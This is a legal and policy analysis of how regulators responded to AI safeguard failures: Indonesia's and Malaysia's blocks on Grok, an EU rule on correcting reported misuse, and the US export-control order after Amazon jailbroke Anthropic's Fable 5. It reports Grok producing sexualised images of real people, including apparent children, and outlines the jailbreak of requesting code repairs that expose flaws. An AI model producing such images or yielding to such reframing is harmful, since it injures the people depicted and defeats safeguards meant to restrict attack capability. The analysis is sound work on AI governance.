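Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets the authorities warn a company that breaks the rules and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. A refusal is therefore enough for suspension even if the case isn't serious. But the authorities must first show that the company broke the rules, and it must have refused an official order, not just a researcher's request.

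The measures do not provide for a hearing, but China's general law on administrative penalties lets a company respond before the authorities penalise it, and request a hearing if they intend to make it halt its business. The right to a hearing probably applies to the suspension of an AI service.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, and many asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Some of the photographs showed children. Grok is built into X, which xAI owned, and anyone could reply to a posted photograph and tell the chatbot to change it. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that in 11 days Grok had made about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000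 that appeared to show children.

Malaysia's internet regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026, asking for effective technical and moderation safeguards to stop Grok from producing such images. The companies replied on 7 and 9 January. According to the MCMC, they relied mainly on users reporting harmful images after Grok had made them. The MCMC considered this inadequate because user reporting did not address the risks in the tool's design. On 11 January it restricted access to Grok and said the restriction would stay until effective safeguards were in place.

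Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier. Its communications ministry had said that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against making pornography from photographs of Indonesians, and warned that the ministry might cut off access. When it imposed the block, the ministry also summoned X to explain itself. It relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to make sure they do not contain or help spread prohibited content. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights.

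The companies had at first publicly placed responsibility on users. Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said it removed illegal material and suspended the accounts behind it. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, although people could still make images for free in the separate Grok app. The limit made offenders easier to identify but did not stop Grok from producing illegal images.

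X announced a more direct fix on 14 January, after both countries had acted. It said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that these applied to paying users too. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X told the MCMC about its additional safeguards. The regulator said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking. The ministry said its decision was conditional and that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

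The blocks lasted 12 days in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. They probably contributed to the change, but it is hard to say how much, because X was also under pressure from other governments. In January the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The fix was incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the second half of January still obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts, even after telling the chatbot that the people shown had not consented. Both governments restored access because of X's promises and the safeguards it had introduced, before anyone had shown that the safeguards worked reliably.

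### Why Grok was a different kind of case

Most people who misused Grok did not need a jailbreak, because they could get the image by asking for it in plain words. Indonesia and Malaysia therefore objected to missing safeguards and asked for general protection rather than a fix for one reported technique. The Fable 5 dispute, by contrast, was about a way around the model's extensive safeguards.

The evidence was also much simpler. The images were public, and the victims could recognise themselves. A regulator did not have to estimate what an attacker might do with the output, because making the image was itself the harm. By contrast, when a jailbreak gets a model to find software flaws, the same answer may help an attacker or an engineer trying to fix them. How much the model adds to existing tools also matters less in the Grok case, since the existence of other "undressing" apps does not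 make an image from Grok less harmful to the person in it.

X could also stop Grok from undressing real people without blocking many legitimate requests, whereas blocking security questions interferes with people's work. A regulator can therefore demand near-total prevention of sexual deepfakes with less concern about false positives.

The procedure in this case is a better guide for jailbreak disputes than the subject matter. Malaysia told the companies what was wrong, considered two replies, gave a reason for rejecting them and said what would end the restriction. The block came eight days after the first notice. X and xAI offered a remedy rather than flatly refusing to act, but it worked only after the harm had happened. A regulator that asks for a fix will often get this kind of answer, and has to judge whether the remedy fits the problem.

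Blocking was also a cruder remedy than a withdrawal. Both companies were based abroad, so each government relied on local internet providers to block access, and determined users could get around the blocks with a virtual private network.

### The EU's new duty to correct reported misuse

The EU later wrote a rule that covers both missing safeguards and jailbreaks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amends the AI Act to ban certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

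A system can fall under the ban even if its developer never intended it to make such images. This happens if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes to the system, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to "correct observed or reported misuse". On the natural reading, the safeguards must do both, so good filters at launch are not enough if the developer ignores later reports.

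The regulation's introductory text says that misuse includes getting around the safeguards, and that a developer should respond to observed or reported misuse with corrective measures that are adequate and reasonable for the system. This text is not binding in itself, but courts use it to interpret the law. A developer therefore risks offering a banned product if it learns of a jailbreak that reliably produces these images and does nothing. It could defend not fixing the jailbreak only by showing that no reasonable correction was available or that its existing safeguards were adequate.

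The AI Office enforces the ban for a chatbot like Grok, which runs on its developer's own model and is part of a very large platform, and can order a system's withdrawal. Before it formally finds a breach, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The developer can respond and offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. Fines for prohibited AI systems can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for ignoring a request under Article 93.

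In this one area, EU law makes failing to deal with a reported jailbreak part of the offence. This was fairly easy to legislate because lawmakers had already decided that the output was unacceptable. Extending the rule to cybersecurity or biology would be harder because lawmakers would first have to specify which answers a model must never give, and many dangerous answers also have legitimate uses.

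## The Fable 5 report and the order of 12 June 2026

The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Anthropic released them. In those three days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, Amazon's chief executive told the government about it, and officials tried to get Anthropic to take the models down. Journalists have established most of this sequence, but what the two sides said to each other is harder to establish because nearly all the witnesses are anonymous and close to one side.

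### The launch of the two models

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 partners and then added about 40 more US software companies (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The partners were meant to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

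On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to everyone else. Only these safeguards separated Fable 5 from a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so a flaw in them mattered more than a flaw in an ordinary chatbot's safeguards would. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

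Anthropic tested the new safeguards with a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, for instance to plan an attack or to write an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system). The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, the British AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing, which suggests that a skilled attacker with more time might find one.

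The launch post defined a universal jailbreak as a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Although none was found, many lesser jailbreaks could still exist, and Anthropic warned that some would probably remain. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official later complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. But developers of comparable models also know that their models could be jailbroken.

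Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified officials of the release several times beforehand and that they had not objected. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, people close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days before the launch. Administration officials nonetheless complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order of 2 June. According to The Decoder, the company released Fable 5 before the order's review process was in place, which probably added to officials' frustration. But that process was voluntary, so the order did not oblige Anthropic to wait.

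### What Amazon's researchers reported

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, stress-tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch. Anthropic privately showed the Amazon researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who has given the most detailed public description of their findings. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes tests on open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which the researchers had planted flaws.

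Fable 5 declined when the researchers asked it to check this code for security problems, but it complied when they asked for ordinary repairs instead, and its repairs exposed the flaws. The researchers then turned the output by hand, over several steps, into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

Anthropic gave a slightly different description on 30 June, saying that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In its statement of 12 June, it had mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities and no exploit code. Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same scripts, since the usual way to test a repair is to attack the program before and after making it. A national security official could reasonably see such a script as a weapon, even though a defender would see it as a routine check.

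Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to measure the capability gain. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that attempted the exploit demonstration succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. On this evidence, what Amazon demonstrated gave an attacker almost nothing that other models didn't already provide.

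The comparison is limited because the researchers already knew about the flaws or had planted them, and weaker models could find them too. The results therefore don't show whether the same approach would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the evidence it cites comes from these easier flaws.

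Moussouris concluded that Fable 5 had done what defenders need a coding model to do, and that the government should not have responded with an export control. She also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because a model has to find flaws in order to repair them. Anthropic's later fix produced extra false positives, which suggests that she was partly right.

She is well qualified to judge, having co-written the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and by her own account she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Other security professionals signed an open letter with her against the order without having seen the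 report. Her argument is also awkward for Anthropic, because if repairing code inevitably reveals its flaws, anyone who asks Fable 5 for repairs can get around a safeguard that stops it from looking for flaws.

The government's assessment was much graver. A White House official told Politico that officials had reviewed Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and that the agency saw sufficient evidence of a serious vulnerability, according to Hindustan Times' summary of the article, *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. The official did not explain the agency's reasoning. Herrera and Nolan say the Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5 and before anyone found the jailbreak.

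One possible reason is an unconfirmed story about Mythos 5. Thubron reports in *White House warms to Anthropic after replacing "weirdo" Dario Amodei in talks* that Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him the model broke into nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. If true, this would explain why the NSA feared the underlying model, but it wouldn't show that Amazon's method could unlock the same abilities in Fable 5.

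CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, later examined both Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Two parts of the US government therefore seem to have judged the same safeguards very differently, although the public knows each judgement only through a party to the dispute. The judgements may be compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a serious vulnerability.

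### 11 and 12 June

Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else, according to Amazon sources cited by Herrera and Nolan. He mentioned the jailbreak, and the officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos, largely because of the danger that AI-powered attacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors.

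A source told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests because of this request or on its own initiative. The Financial Times dated Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday, while most other reports put it on Thursday. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

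The times below, for Friday 12 June, are in US Eastern Time. Several come from one side only.

| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before noon | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others meet to discuss the model | Politico, in Hindustan Times |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the company offers other executives while he is unavailable | Person close to Anthropic, in Hindustan Times |
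| 1:00 pm | The government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic source, in Axios |
| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei joins the discussions | Person close to Anthropic, in Hindustan Times |
| 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out | Calculated from the 1:00 pm call |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios |

Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He thought they had misunderstood the problem, and argued that the bypass was specific and did not open up the whole model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of Politico's account in *The Once And Future Fable #2*. In it, officials say that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told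 him he was making a bad decision.

The order came as a letter from Lutnick, issued under export-control powers. It required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the requirement took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone.

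### Rival accounts of the refusal

In a post on Saturday, David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix or withdraw the model because he did not think the jailbreak was serious. Sacks argued that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to describe as anything but serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces part of the post, which Sacks opens by saying he believed all this after talking to people inside and outside government. The post is therefore mostly second-hand evidence, and the published accounts of the calls do not name him as a participant.

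Another official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. An official told Axios that these conversations had begun early on Friday. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real.

People close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. They said officials had neither begged nor asked for cooperation, and had only set a 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat. One said the company had immediately tried to find out what the threat was "so we could remediate it", and another told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Officials also said staff had told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false".

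The two sides' times are easier to reconcile than their descriptions. More than five hours passed between the first request for Amodei and the letter, so officials could truthfully speak of hours of talks. Anthropic could also truthfully speak of a 90-minute ultimatum, although the government waited almost three hours after the deadline before acting. By the time Amodei spoke to officials, they had already warned the company that they would impose export rules, according to Anthropic's own source in Axios.

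The complaint about missing details is only partly convincing. Amazon had already given Anthropic its findings, and by Friday night the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. Amodei also knew enough during the calls to argue that the bypass was narrow. The complaint is stronger if the point is that officials never explained why they considered this jailbreak a national security threat. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

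### Earlier disputes and the report of Chinese access

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred its models from military contracts. Anthropic had refused terms allowing any lawful use of its models because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected with the order. But the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded to the order on X by writing that every passing day proved his department right to have dropped the company. His remark makes retaliation easier to suspect, though no published account places him on the calls with Amodei.

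A dispute about access to Mythos is more directly relevant. In the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to join Project Glasswing, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a Washington Post report that these additional organisations already had access and included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Some reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

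The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this company, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off the company's access without any such threat. Either way, officials had considered export controls before Amazon called. This weakens the claim that they turned to export controls only because Amodei refused to act on the jailbreak, though his refusal may still have been decisive.

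The day after the order, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The only source was an anonymous person familiar with the matter, and it was unclear which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Some later coverage said that the group was suspected of using Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article does not make that connection.

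Mowshowitz suspected that this report was a garbled version of the story about the South Korean company. That is plausible, and it would mean that the alleged access came through Glasswing, where partners used Mythos with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not have prevented it. If officials acted partly for this reason without telling Anthropic, the company could not have addressed their concern by fixing the jailbreak.

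### What Anthropic refused

The evidence best supports the view that Anthropic denied the report showed a serious fault and refused to withdraw the model on demand. Anthropic had studied the report, and it argued privately and publicly that the bypass was minor. Officials also describe Amodei as dismissing the danger, so the two sides largely agree on this point. No account describes him agreeing to take the models down before the order arrived.

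Sacks's other charge, that Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak, is much less certain. One side says that Anthropic would do nothing, and the other that it wanted details to repair the problem. Wanting details would still fall short of agreeing to fix the flaw while keeping the model running, since nobody has described Anthropic offering, on 12 June, a specific repair or a date for one. Anthropic did build a new classifier within the next 18 days, but because it was under a ban, we can infer little about what it would have done voluntarily.

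Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this type of problem would take weeks, so Anthropic could hardly have fixed the jailbreak within 90 minutes. The demand to fix it or withdraw the model in that time was in practice a demand to withdraw the model, which Anthropic declined to do.

The evidence also does not fit the view that Anthropic admitted a danger and chose to tolerate it. Anthropic had accepted from the start that narrow jailbreaks would exist, but it argued on 12 June that this one gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

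The biggest gap concerns what the government wanted fixed. Mowshowitz pointed out that blocking Amazon's technique was probably easy, but making the model immune to jailbreaks was probably impossible. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, which suggests the government wanted the easier fix. But according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted in the days after the order on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If officials made that demand on the calls with Amodei, they were asking for something no AI developer could deliver.

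## Whether export-control law allowed the order

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign rivals. The law has no rule about jailbreaks or about developers that refuse to fix them, but it lets officials act quickly, in private and against a single company. It is doubtful whether the law also let them cut off people who only use a model over the internet, and no court has decided the question.

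### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exporting "dual-use" items, civilian products that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

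A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Showing the same designs to a permanent resident of the United States does not count as an export.

BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a new rule. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular export and takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concerned specific customers who might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, whereas the letter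 to Anthropic covered every foreign customer.

### The letter of 12 June

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions it covered:

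- sending the model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff

Foreign persons include companies incorporated abroad, but not US citizens or permanent residents. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, requires the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text on FindLaw allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. This helps the government, since Congress clearly expected letters of this kind. But the section applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a separate process involving several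 departments and a public comment period. Lutnick sent his letter three days after Fable 5's launch, too soon for a public consultation on that model, so the department would have to show that an earlier identification covered it.

The other provision, section 744.22 of the regulations, deals with foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* requires exporters to get a licence if they know that an item is intended for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The bureau can also require a licence by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in these countries.

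The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that this finding had some factual basis, given what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The department could reply that a control limited to China would achieve little, because a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a company in another country. That is a reasonable argument for checking foreign customers closely, but a less convincing one for making a Canadian programmer wait for official approval before using the model.

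Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick's letter gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he had warned of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick stated the conclusion that the regulation requires but gave no supporting facts. He did not specify which intelligence uses he had in mind or which controlled items the models would help someone develop or use.

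The letter also did not mention cybersecurity or the warning from Amazon's chief executive, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It therefore did not give a jailbreak as the reason for the order, and no published account of the letter says it mentioned a refusal to fix one. The public learned about the jailbreak and the refusal from Anthropic, David Sacks and anonymous officials.

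### Whether a prompt and its reply are an export

The letter restricted exports of the "model". When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model stays on computers Anthropic controls and only the answer is sent abroad. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered whether the government might be treating the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model as the export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. He wrote it on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

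Model weights fit the law best, because giving a foreign person a copy looks like an ordinary release of technology. Under the Biden administration, BIS had already put weights on the control list through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it only in November 2026, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

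Fable 5's users never receive its weights, so a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The model's outputs reach the user. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone in Moscow, the government could argue that the code was information necessary for using a controlled hacking tool, and therefore "technology" under the regulations. Rozenshtein thought this was arguable. A jailbreak matters most under this theory, because working safeguards would stop the model from producing such answers. He concluded that a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters were good enough, which was the point in dispute.

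The letter does not fit this theory well. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without mentioning individual outputs or naming any controlled item that they would help someone build or use. The department would also have been restricting answers that nobody had requested yet. Most of what Fable 5 writes, such as contract summaries, has nothing to do with controlled items.

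The government could argue that using the model is itself an export, regardless of what the model outputs. This would justify the order's full breadth, but it conflicts with the department's guidance. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. BIS reasoned that a company renting out computing power does not ship or transmit anything controlled to its customer.

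For foreign nationals inside the United States, the answer depends on whether Anthropic "releases" the model to them. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it does not. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to an item is not a release, and that briefly seeing the item is not necessarily one, because neither necessarily reveals the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

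The essay also compares the model to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code. A foreign national in the United States can therefore receive a finished program without the developer having made a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could sometimes work out part of the source code from it. A chatbot user receives even less, because the program stays with the developer. The comparison doesn't help with users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For them, the argument depends on the cloud opinions.

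The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities even if whoever trains it never sees the original's weights. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can transfer the technology, the government could argue that giving access to the model amounts to a release.

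The essay replies that the regulations exclude object code even though people can reverse-engineer it. This reply is strong for an ordinary user, who could not reproduce the model from a few dozen answers, but weaker for a company that collects millions of answers in order to copy it. Distillation could therefore justify action against suspicious accounts or bulk use more easily than a ban on every foreign user. It would also remain a concern after Anthropic had fixed Amazon's jailbreak, because a company can train a useful copy on answers that no safeguard blocks.

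Gizmodo reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access. If using a model isn't an export, a licence requirement for exports does not cover it, and Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers while it secured the weights. But Anthropic would have faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, so it had good reason to follow the broader reading.

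A less persuasive argument on Anthropic's side is the Harvard Law Review essay's suggestion that Fable 5 might qualify for an exemption for widely distributed software. Anthropic had distributed access to Fable 5, not the software itself, and its main objection to the order depends on that difference.

Other laws offered no easy substitute. The Treasury Department's sanctions powers can cover services, and its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control on any model above stated technical thresholds. Developers would know in advance which models needed a licence, but BIS would still have to show that using a model remotely counts as an export.

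On these arguments, the order was defensible as applied to foreign employees who could obtain the weights, but much less defensible for the far larger number of people who only sent prompts.

### Review by the courts

A court might have let the order stand even if it found the legal basis weak, for example because it doubted that a prompt is an export. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge unreasonable or poorly explained decisions by federal agencies. Someone affected by an "is informed" letter can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but such claims are hard to win. When Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its place on a trade blacklist, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2022 that the company had to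 show a plain violation of a clear and specific limit in the statute.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, who had lost access to Fable 5. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying that AI advances too fast for it to regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under the Act and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

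Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the administration at the time and publicly thanked officials for working to resolve the matter. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

Legion dropped its claims about two weeks into the case, after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). A short restriction can easily end before a judge rules on it, so the department could use the same legal theory again before any court has approved or rejected it.

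### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding and whether the department had followed the process for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other public models, including ones with downloadable weights, had the same capability.

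On the disputed refusal, the members asked whether officials had sought a voluntary pause, restriction or repair of the model from Anthropic before issuing the order, and whether they had given the company the facts and a chance to respond. The provisions that Lutnick cited did not require officials to do either. By contrast, the US vehicle safety agency must publish its evidence and hear objections before ordering a recall.

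At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. One bureau can therefore impose a worldwide licence requirement with less outside scrutiny than a single licence application requires.

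Kessler would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns beforehand. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done this evaluation itself, he said such assessments took place elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. S&P Global's report of his testimony does not mention a refusal by Anthropic.

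Congress had already been considering extending the law to remote use. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS control foreigners' access to US technology over the internet, in addition to exports. BIS would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Because that test concerns the danger of the technology, a jailbreak could help meet it, but the developer's refusal to fix the jailbreak would not be a separate ground for control.

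The bill makes the government's reading of the existing law harder to defend. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, they said that the 2018 Act did not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the change. This suggests that the bureau was unsure of its position five months before the order, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, since legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

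By 17 November 2026 the Senate had not passed the bill, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

BIS has meanwhile gone further without new legislation, issuing a rule in mid-November on foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's lawyers question whether the 2018 Act supports all of it. The rule covers advanced chips and the servers that contain them, and works largely through licences for supplying that hardware, so it does not settle whether using an AI model is an export.

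### Whether the refusal was a legal ground

The provisions that Lutnick cited base restrictions on the nature of the technology and the risk that certain foreign users will get it, not on a developer's refusal to fix a jailbreak. If a model poses such a risk, BIS can send a letter even to a developer that has cooperated fully; otherwise, refusing every request for a fix gives BIS no reason to act. The Act also limits the use of its powers to a list of objectives, according to the official text on GovInfo. Phillips-Robins likewise wrote that export laws do not give the government a general licence to ban unsafe products or punish irresponsible companies.

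Officials could still count a refusal as evidence of risk, because a foreign intelligence agency is more likely to obtain serious hacking abilities if a jailbreak unlocks them and the developer leaves it open. Lutnick himself later linked safeguards to the risk of diversion. In his letter of 26 June, which partly lifted the controls, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

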